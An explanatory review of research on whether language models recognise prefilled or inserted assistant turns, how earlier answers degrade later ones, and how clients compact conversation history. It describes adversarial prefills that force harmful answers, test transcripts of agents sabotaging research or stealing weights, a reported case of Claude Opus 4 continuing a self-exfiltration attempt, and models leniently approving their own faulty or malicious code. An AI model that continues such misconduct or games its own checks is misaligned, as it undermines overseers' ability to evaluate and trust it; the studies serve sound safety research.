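Claude's explanations suggest that the 95% came partly from the unusual format of the inserted text. Outsiders could not insert text into Claude's real, hidden reasoning, so the researchers put it in the visible answer after a thinking tag. Claude seldom writes such a tag in reply to a casual question, and 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning cited an unusual structure of this kind. The tag was probably not the only clue, since the untouched answers printed in the paper for comparison also contain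 one. Still, the 95% is weak evidence of how often Claude would notice a well-made insertion. For complete earlier answers, which involve no tag, balanced accuracy reached only about 70% even with better questions.

A warning in the system prompt raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. But when Claude's earlier answer was genuine, Claude moved away from it 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning. A developer who adds such a warning can therefore expect the model to abandon some answers it did write.

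### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across all the models and kinds of insertion, detecting an insertion was barely correlated with resisting it (0.08). In one of the clearest examples, Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, which normally prefers a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn. They inserted an earlier answer in favour of the lawn and asked for a final choice. Claude switched back to wildflowers and explained that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It resisted the inserted answer but still treated it as its own.

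Detection depended mainly on style. When another model rephrased the insertion without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had almost no consistent effect on resistance, which depended on whether the insertion opposed the model's usual choice. Part of that result follows from the definition of resistance, since a model that usually chooses tea has no reason to switch when the insertion argues for tea.

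A model with firm preferences can thus resist an insertion without noticing it. A model can also go along with an insertion it is able to recognize, especially when the insertion is the start of its answer. Claude then has to continue from a half-finished sentence and often completes the argument, although it will disown the opening if asked afterwards.

The gap was wider when the stakes were higher. On 331 questions about ethics and AI behaviour, Claude's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When Claude objected, it called the question loaded or described the inserted text as its own mistake. It almost never suggested that someone else had written the text.

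### Disowning harmful answers

A model may disown a turn because the text is harmful, even if it cannot tell who wrote it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested how far this explains models' reports. They gave ten open models harmful requests, forced each answer to begin as though the model had agreed, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

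When the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed, on average, 25.3% of the answers as intended. Qwen3-14B did best, claiming about 87% of its ordinary answers and 13% of the forced ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters barely distinguished the two, or claimed the forced answers more often. Claims to forced answers are partly true, because the researchers supplied only the opening and the model wrote the rest.

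The wording of the question changed the result completely for some models. When Nguyen and colleagues asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not somebody had. Qwen3-14B would usually deny both that it had meant a forced answer and that anyone had tampered with the answer. If it were identifying who wrote the answer, the two replies should agree.

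The models' explanations were mostly about safety or intent. Llama models cited their policies, and Gemma models gave a failure of their safety protocols as the cause. To test the role of refusal, Nguyen and colleagues altered the weights of six models to remove a direction in their internal state that is associated with refusing. The difference between forced and ordinary answers almost vanished in all six. This is good evidence that the ability depends on refusal, but not conclusive, because removing a random direction also shrank the difference in several models, and in Qwen3-14B by about as much.

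When the inserted text was harmless but off-topic, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models no longer distinguished forced answers from their own, which also suggests that refusal explains the Qwen results. The two larger Gemma models still distinguished them, so refusal can't be the whole explanation for every model.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models to answer the question about intent correctly, and all six models with at least 8 billion parameters improved. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and most of the trained models became more likely to continue a harmful opening. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using an independent filter for harmful output instead of relying on the model's own report.

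### Longer and more realistic conversations

Wang and colleagues also tried 500 artificial transcripts like those safety researchers use, in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or stealing a model's weights. They cut each transcript off partway, had a model continue it, and asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered that it had not written them in 88% of cases.

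That figure has no control for false alarms. A model that always denied writing transcripts with serious misconduct, even when it had written them, would score just as well. A control would require genuine transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.5 had misbehaved just as badly, and these are hard to obtain.

Harmless transcripts allow a proper comparison, because models can produce them on request. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 such transcripts of coding tasks, other agent work and ordinary chats, and asked six models which ones they had written. The results depended heavily on the setting and on how the question was worded. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy was 54% with the basic question and 86% with one that explained insertion in detail. GPT-5.2 did well on chats and poorly on code, while Claude Opus 4.5 did the opposite.

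Some of the apparent skill came from clues that have little to do with authorship:

- **Success.** Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 claimed successful coding runs more readily than failed ones. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."
- **A habit of saying no.** Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. On other models' runs alone, it would have looked excellent.
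- **Hidden formatting.** The testing software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. People could not see the tags in the transcript viewer, but the models received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Removing them shifted its results on chats by 24 percentage points.

*Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also found the ability shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets.

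### Spotting the odd turn in a fixed conversation

Different models produce different transcripts, which makes their scores hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore built 2,772 test items from 198 existing conversations and gave the same items to 14 models. In most items, they replaced one assistant turn with text from another source. The model had to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns. It could do this by noticing that the turn did not match the rest, without recognising its own writing.

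The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious.

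If the ratings for original and replaced turns follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of original turns will catch only about 13% of the replaced ones. The models were also poor at identifying which sentences had been replaced. In one item, another model had written all 13 sentences of a turn, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out one.

When the researchers asked models only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of the replies from any model mentioned tampering, so the absence of such a mention is almost no evidence that a history is intact. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with a passage about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of an insertion at 100% when asked, but when told to carry on, it ignored the passage and returned to the original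 subject.

The newest models in these tests were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and both companies have released several models since. Results differed so much between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that they may not hold for later models. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject prefills, so clients can insert only complete earlier answers, the kind of insertion that Opus 4.5 flagged least often.

### Going easy on assistant turns

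A model that treats a turn as its own may also rate it too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. They presented the same action either in a user turn of a new conversation or in an assistant turn, as something the model had just done.

Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in an assistant turn. With code written by GPT-5, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous assistant turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings of faulty patches rose most. In one test with code that followed a malicious instruction, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch.

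The effect was strongest when the model had really written the action, and weak or absent when a person or another model had. Telling the model "you wrote this" made little difference by itself. These results fit those of G. and Lindsey, who also found that a model processes its own text differently without being asked about it. The results don't show that the model could name the author, since a familiar style might be enough to make it lenient.

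A developer who wants a model to check its own work should start a new conversation and present the work in a user turn. They should also test the checker on work the same model produced. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on a fixed set of other people's examples can make a checker look more reliable than it will be in use.

### Tests that replay edited transcripts

Researchers sometimes write a harmful plan as if the model had written it, to see whether the model continues it. If the model notices the insertion, it may seem safer than it is, and a simple formula gives the size of this error.

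Let *d* be the share of trials in which the model recognises the insertion, *c*₁ the rate at which it then continues the bad behaviour, and *c*₀ the rate when it takes the earlier turns for its own. The researcher observes

*d* × *c*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *c*₀,

but wants to know *c*₀. Suppose that a model would continue 10% of the plans it believes it started and none of those it recognises as inserted. If it recognises half of them, the test will report 5%, and the model will look twice as safe as it is.

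Nobody has measured how large this error is. In the 500 transcripts of misconduct, GPT-5.2 declined to continue about 94% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Wang and colleagues note that newer models may do better because they are better behaved, recognise misconduct more easily, detect the insertion or suspect a test. The low correlation between detection and resistance suggests that a model can notice an insertion without changing what it does. But a model's belief about what it wrote evidently can affect its behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself to an outside system once it believed it had begun one.

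Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers measure detection and resistance in the same experiment and report them separately. Researchers should ask about authorship after the model has continued the transcript, since an earlier warning would change the behaviour under study. They should also ask about transcripts that the model did write. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a model that recognises insertions from one that denies writing anything. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, denied writing nearly all of its coding runs. Researchers should also word the question in several ways, because the answers vary so much.

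The next check is to read the raw API requests, because a transcript viewer may hide details that reveal an insertion, such as the tags the testing software added to GPT-5.2's messages. Tool calls in another model's format are a similar clue.

Researchers can also make the inserted turns more realistic. When the writer had five genuine answers to imitate, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 9–35% to 0–6%. Resistance also fell, but by less. An insertion may affect the model even if the model doesn't report it. G. and Lindsey found that an opening on an unexpected topic raised the entropy of the text that followed, so the model's continuation is not quite what it would have written after its own opening.

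Wang and colleagues want companies that develop frontier models to measure prefill awareness before each release. Those companies can insert text into a model's real reasoning, whereas outsiders testing Claude had to imitate that reasoning with a visible tag.

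## How earlier answers affect later ones

If a model guesses in an answer, the next request includes that guess as ordinary text under the assistant tag, and the model may treat it as a fact. Some writers call the spread of such errors context pollution.

A problem used in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) shows how this could happen. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. Suppose the model answers three hours, and the user then adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is now five hours, because 8 melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. The model has all the facts, but if it adjusts its earlier answer instead of starting again, it might reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. It would then reply 4.2 hours, ignoring the melting during the extra time.

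Conversations also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's earlier answers. When a user gives instructions piece by piece, the model has to gather them from several messages. A long history can lower accuracy whatever it contains. The same conversation can also succeed on one run and fail on the next by chance. An experiment that measures the effect of earlier answers has to separate it from these other causes.

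### Sharded conversations

Laban and Hayashi measured the total decline. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into "shards", the first stating the goal and each later one adding a detail. The instructions asked models to write Python functions, database queries or API calls, solve school mathematics problems, describe tables, or summarise documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each setting on each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

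On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instruction was split into shards and spread over several messages than when it came whole in one message. The rewording in the shards explains little of this drop, because models that received all the shards at once, as a list, scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores fell even when the instruction was split into only two parts.

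Splitting a task across several turns does not hurt performance if the model can complete each part separately. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, the same two models translated it about as well as when they received the whole document at once.

The paper's opening chart shows a fall of 35%, not 39%, and Laban and Hayashi do not explain the difference. The 39% is a relative fall, which they calculated for each model and task and then averaged. The 35% is probably a fall in percentage points on the four tasks with pass/fail scoring, where the average dropped from about 84% to 49%.

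### Aptitude and reliability

Laban and Hayashi also asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs, on a scale of 0 to 100, and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile,
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Reliability is 100 minus unreliability. Aptitude thus describes a model's best runs, and unreliability the gap between its best and worst.

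In the paper's example, a model always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. In sharded conversations, its average falls to 60. If it always solves six tasks and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability has risen to 90.

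The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

These measures can make a general decline look like inconsistency. Suppose a model's chance of passing a test falls from 99% to 60%. Over ten runs, it will usually still pass several times, so its aptitude stays at 100, but it will also fail several times, so its unreliability rises from about 0 to 100. The figures show that most models could still solve most of the tasks on a good run, but not that chance caused the failures.

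Reducing randomness did not make GPT-4o reliable in sharded conversations. The lowest randomness setting cut its unreliability to 2.8 points when it received a single complete message, but unreliability stayed near 30 in sharded conversations, even when the simulated user had the same setting. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to the way one different token in an early turn can change the course of the rest of the conversation.

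### Evidence that early answers do harm

In the programming and mathematics conversations, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. Correct programs from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction, which suggests that models add to their old drafts rather than start again. Both findings are correlations. The problems that lead a model to answer early may also be harder to solve.

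In a more informative test, Laban and Hayashi ended some sharded conversations with a reminder that repeated every shard, so the model had all the instructions in one place. The table shows average scores on the four pass/fail tasks.

| Model | All shards at once | Sharded | Sharded, then all shards repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

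For GPT-4o, the reminder recovered about 17 of the 32 points lost, so scattered instructions seem to explain much of the decline. The conversation before the reminder, including the model's own answers, probably caused the remaining 14-point loss. This division is rough, because the reminder also gave the model an extra attempt.

### Replacing the earlier answers

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the model's own answers but not the user's messages, to isolate the effect of those answers. They used the same six tasks and tested five models, two of them much newer than those in the original study. All five still did worse in sharded conversations. On a scale of 0 to 1, the drop was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest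 drop, so a model's results on single questions only imperfectly predict how it handles a conversation.

Li and colleagues then replaced every assistant turn before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041). The five drops average .186, so replacing the earlier answers recovered only about 15% of the loss.

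The small average gain of .027 combines large effects in both directions. Scores for API calls rose by .223, and all five models improved on them. Scores for code fell by .133, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. DeepSeek lost .149 overall, which means the other four models gained about .07 on average, or roughly 40% of their own drop. On the pass/fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

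Replacing the model's turns with "Acknowledged" may itself cause some of the harm. If the model asked a yes-or-no question and the user answered "yes", the replacement removes the question but leaves the "yes". Li and colleagues note that their results apply only to the user messages already recorded, since a real user would have responded differently to different answers.

They also checked whether the gain came from a shorter history. In 264 conversations, they compared a single "Acknowledged" with the same word repeated until it matched the length of the original answer. The gains were .069 and .068. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −.039 to .035, so length could still have had a small effect. They limited each answer to 1,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents with histories of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

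Adding any user message, even a neutral one, changes how a model behaves. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), a study of how biased user messages affect eight models, therefore compares a biased message with both a neutral message and no message. A row of identical one-word replies may also influence the model, and neither version of the replacement test can remove that effect.

### Changing one answer at a time

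To find out which answers mattered, Li and colleagues also replaced one earlier answer at a time with "Acknowledged", had the model regenerate all its later answers, and compared the final score with the original. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one such replacement improved the score.

This figure makes the effect look larger than it is. Li and colleagues chose only conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. On the pass/fail tasks, every chosen conversation had failed, so a second run could only match or beat the old score. Even if earlier answers had no effect, some of these conversations would succeed on a second run by chance.

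Each conversation also had about six chances to improve, one for each answer replaced. If every replacement had an independent 15.5% chance of success, the proportion of conversations with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.155)⁶ ≈ 64%.

A modest success rate per attempt would therefore be enough to produce the headline figure. The actual rate per answer was higher, at 31.5%, and the successes were concentrated in certain conversations. Most replacements (57.6%) did not change the result, and 10.8% made it worse.

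To measure the role of chance, Li and colleagues took 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations and regenerated the later answers both with and without the replacement. The replacement still raised the score by .085 on average (95% confidence interval .027 to .154), so for this model it has an effect beyond that of a new attempt. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

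The control does not rule out the possibility that almost any change to the answer would have helped, because the unedited rerun keeps an answer from a conversation known to have failed. Li and colleagues could test this by replacing the answer with a reworded version that makes the same claims. If that helped as much as replacing it with "Acknowledged", the claims in the answer would not be the cause of the failure.

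When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. An answer's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect, so a client can't find the harmful answers by their position.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors in a much simpler task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

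A long task like this will often fail even if no mistake affects a later turn. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *H* steps without an error is *p*ᴴ. This reaches one half at

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*),

which is about 69 steps for a model that is 99% accurate. To exclude this effect, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on.

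They then wrote the earlier assistant turns themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, which shows the effect of length, while very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. But accuracy fell in these models too as the share of planted errors rose.

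Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn from the history as they would from worked examples. A developer who writes a few ideal email labels into the history uses the same tendency. If the examples are wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total. Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, while asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve it. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in tests of agents that shop online or do simulated household tasks.

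### Whether reasoning prevents the harm

Reasoning removed the effect in this task. When Sinha and colleagues turned it on in Qwen3 models, accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those totals.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. The other is that Qwen3's earlier reasoning is absent from the history, so the model starts fresh on each turn. If the second reason matters, the result may not hold for recent Claude models, which keep their reasoning from all earlier turns.

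In Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as poorly as the other models, keeping 64% and 61% of their single-message scores. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models' replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

In the adding task, a model that reasons can recalculate the total from the user's words. In a sharded conversation, it also has to detect that it filled a gap in the instructions with a guess, and then discard everything it built on that guess.

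The drop in sharded conversations persists in the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Because answers were limited to 1,000 tokens each, the results do not show whether long reasoning would remove the drop.

### Keeping an answer and giving it up

A model can also be less likely to change an earlier answer when that answer is visible. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then had a chance to reconsider. In half of the conditions, "xx" replaced its first answer in the history. The model changed its choice 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the model received no new advice, it never changed its choice.

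Yet models also give up correct answers under mild pressure. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short challenge nine times. With "Think again", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. With "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 31.5% to 19.1%. As a control, the researchers repeated the original question to Gemini nine times instead of challenging it, and accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points, so the growing history of answers was not enough to cause the decline.

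He and colleagues described the changes with a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and *b* the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. After many turns, accuracy approaches

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%, accuracy approaches one third, however high it was at first. The same formula explains why repeated questioning can help on very hard questions. When most first answers are wrong, even random changes will correct some of them. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, began at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and gained about 2 points.

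The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues found that models kept an answer when nobody questioned it but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore change the answer without improving it. Both studies used models that are now old, and GPT-4o was already much steadier than the smaller models He and colleagues tested.

### The same error under a different role

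A model's inability to verify who wrote a turn cannot explain the decline in ordinary sharded conversations, because the model had written the assistant turns in those conversations and they were labeled correctly. The harm also doesn't depend on the model having made the mistake itself, since the text and its role label were enough to cause harm when Sinha and colleagues planted errors in their experiment.

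Wrong statements can also do harm when they are attributed to users or documents. Most of the 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) relied more on claims in documents than on claims by users. Most also failed to distinguish helpful outside information from harmful information.

The role still makes a large difference to whether a model corrects an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without built-in reasoning the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained both the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer was the start of the assistant's reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

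1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's text / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's text, but 28% of the time when it is in the assistant's, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected.

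Training seems to cause much of the blind spot. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", and the typical example has none. The typical example has 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% without any further training. Training one model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

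Tsui's experiment has two limits. The assistant's error was in a prefill, while the user's error came before a new reply, so the error's position could explain part of the difference. The difference may be smaller when the assistant's error is in a finished answer further back in the history. Tsui also wrote or selected the errors, so the experiment tests the effect of the role an error appears under, not of who wrote it. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made and missed as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

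Kumaran and colleagues tested the label more directly. Gemma no longer favoured the visible answer when they described it as another model's, so changing the stated source was enough to change how the model treated the answer. Actual authorship may also matter, since Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards actions they had really written.

Reliable information about authorship would help mainly when the label is false. If the provider told the model that the client had changed 408 to 418, the model would have good reason to discard the 418. In an ordinary conversation, the provider would confirm that the model wrote the mistaken answer itself. If Gemma's behaviour is typical, that could make the model more likely to keep the mistake.

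## Choosing what to keep, shorten or remove

If earlier answers can mislead a model, a client may get better results by sending fewer of them. But a shorter history may lack information needed for the next answer. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it loses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Nothing goes missing, and caching works well | Money, time and room in the context window | The model repeats old mistakes or answers an earlier question |
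| Drop old tool output | It frees a lot of space, and an agent can often fetch the data again | Details that the model read but never wrote down | Repeated tool calls, or invented file contents |
| Keep only recent turns | It is simple and cheap | Early requirements | The model breaks a rule from the start of the conversation |
| Summarise assistant turns | It keeps the thread in little space | Exact wording, code and figures | The user asks for a small change and gets a different text |
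| Restate the task in a fresh conversation | It removes guesses and wrong turns | Whatever the restatement omits | The model reopens settled questions |
| Correct a wrong turn in place | It removes one known error and keeps the rest | A faithful record, unless the client keeps a copy | Later turns still rely on the old answer |

Keeping everything is a sensible default for short conversations. The 20-request example reached 10,100 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window, and prompt caching makes resending it cheap.

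### Dropping old tool output

A coding agent may read dozens of files, and much of that text is useless once the model has acted on it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a beta feature that clears the oldest tool results when a request passes a threshold, by default 100,000 input tokens. The feature keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each cleared result with a placeholder that shows Claude something was removed. The tool calls stay by default, so the context still includes the names of the files Claude opened.

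The server makes these edits before the text reaches Claude, while the client keeps the full history, so the client's copy no longer matches what the model received. The response includes the number of results and tokens cleared, which are worth logging. Clearing also breaks the cached prefix, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time. Developers can also exempt particular tools, such as those whose results the agent could not fetch again.

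*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on agents that had to reproduce research papers. Agents that cleared old tool output and also summarised their histories scored about as well as agents that only summarised. The test covered three papers, with two runs of each setting, so it could have missed a modest drop in scores.

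The evidence for removing failed tool calls is better. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3-8B partway through simulated household tasks, inserted failed actions with their error messages, and let it continue from the same point. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while a neutral insertion of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Deleting one real failure raised the rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, though part of that gain may come from the shorter history. An error message can also stop an agent from repeating the failed action, so a client might keep the latest failure and drop the older ones.

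### Shorter histories in real conversations

Li and colleagues replaced assistant turns in tasks that researchers had split into pieces. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with 5 to 10 exchanges, on subjects such as coding, mathematics, science and creative writing. For every user message after the first, GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) each wrote one reply from the full history and others from reduced histories. GPT-5 then compared the replies in pairs for quality and for staying on topic.

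| What the model received besides the new message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each assistant turn | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous user message and its answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with "[Response provided]" for each answer | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

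"Comparable" is a generous standard, since a reduced history passed if it did better, if the two confidence intervals overlapped, or if the gap was at most 10 percentage points. Even so, summaries often did better than the full text, and led to replies about 25% shorter. Huang and colleagues report using roughly 8 times less context. An earlier abstract of the paper, which covers three reduced histories instead of four, gives "up to" 10 times.

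The main reason is that many messages don't depend on what came before. Of the user messages after the first, 36.4% were new requests that a model could answer with no history. For example, one user asked for an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an unmade Wes Anderson film. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example", which a model can often follow from the user's messages alone. The remaining 33.1% referred to earlier messages without such detail.

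In the main experiment, the assistant turns came from the original chatbots, not from the models under test. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own answers in the history instead, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with those answers removed, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with the full history.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues' definition of context pollution includes errors, inventions and habits of style that spread from earlier answers. In their main example, a user asks GPT-5.2 for code to plot a table of data with UMAP, a method that turns complex data into a two-dimensional map. The code compares data points using Jaccard distance. The user later writes "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, another mapping method. With the UMAP code in the history, GPT-5.2 keeps the Jaccard setting, which Huang and colleagues describe as incompatible with the t-SNE software.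 Without the old code, it writes a version with standard settings. The judge gave the first reply 3 out of 10 and the second 8.

The example also shows that pollution can closely resemble ordinary continuity. A comment in the original code recommended Jaccard for yes-or-no data, and the data had not changed, so a careful programmer might also have tried to keep Jaccard.

To estimate how common pollution is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies. It flagged 104 (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had kept to an earlier plan or assumption even though the user had asked for something else.

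The researchers then took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new replies, so length alone does not explain the problem. But this result was almost certain, because a model can't carry over a Jaccard setting from a history that doesn't contain one. The new replies may have had other faults. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologised for "my earlier replies" and called them "unrelated garbage text", although the researchers had inserted that text.

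### Limits of the judge, and answers that the model needs

One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's judgements and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic. Agreement was good, but a judge that reads a reply may still miss a false fact or code that doesn't run. It may also favour short replies. Qwen3-4B had only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, and the judge's comments mention replies that stop mid-sentence, so anything that shortened Qwen's replies probably helped it.

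Huang and colleagues tried to reduce these risks. They repeated the comparison with a judge that read only the user's messages, in case old answers distracted the judge too, and with one that read only the final answers, without the reasoning. The broad pattern held in both cases. They also ran 103 sharded mathematics problems, which have known answers, and found that removing the earlier answers recovered part of the lost accuracy.

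An average can still hide serious failures. In one conversation, a user asks for references and then writes, "The second one is not working." A model cannot tell which reference the user means without the list. Keeping only the last exchange would be enough in this case, but not if the user came back to the list five turns later. The same problem arises when a user refers back to a character the model invented, a plan the user approved or a draft the user wants to polish.

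A client can't easily predict which messages need the old answers. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide. It kept over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the tokens. A simpler policy is to keep the last exchange or two word for word, summarise older answers, and store the originals where the application can look them up. Huang and colleagues suggest using the summaries as an index to the originals.

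### Compaction tools

Compaction replaces part of a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes three ways to do it:

- **On demand.** The client asks for a summary when it chooses, then sends the returned block in place of the messages it covers. It can keep recent turns word for word, and the conversation can continue while Claude writes the summary. Anthropic recommends this method where it is available.
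- **At a threshold.** The API writes the summary during an ordinary request once the input reaches a set size. This takes the least code.
- **With the developer's own summariser.** The developer controls everything, but on Claude models that check the history before a reasoning block, any recent turns that the client keeps lose their reasoning.

Anthropic expects client-side compaction to be the most common reason that developers have to change their software for that check.

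OpenAI can compact a conversation automatically at a threshold, when the client adds a trigger to a request, or through a separate service. All three methods return an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward. Developers can't read this item, so they can find out what it left out only by testing the model's later answers.

When developers send reasoning items back, OpenAI also advises them to preserve the history that produced those items. Suppose a model compares three hotels and concludes in its reasoning that the second is cheapest. If the client later reorders the list but returns the old reasoning, "the second" refers to the wrong hotel. A client that writes its own summaries should therefore keep the reasoning together with the text it refers to, or drop both.

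### A summary becomes the record

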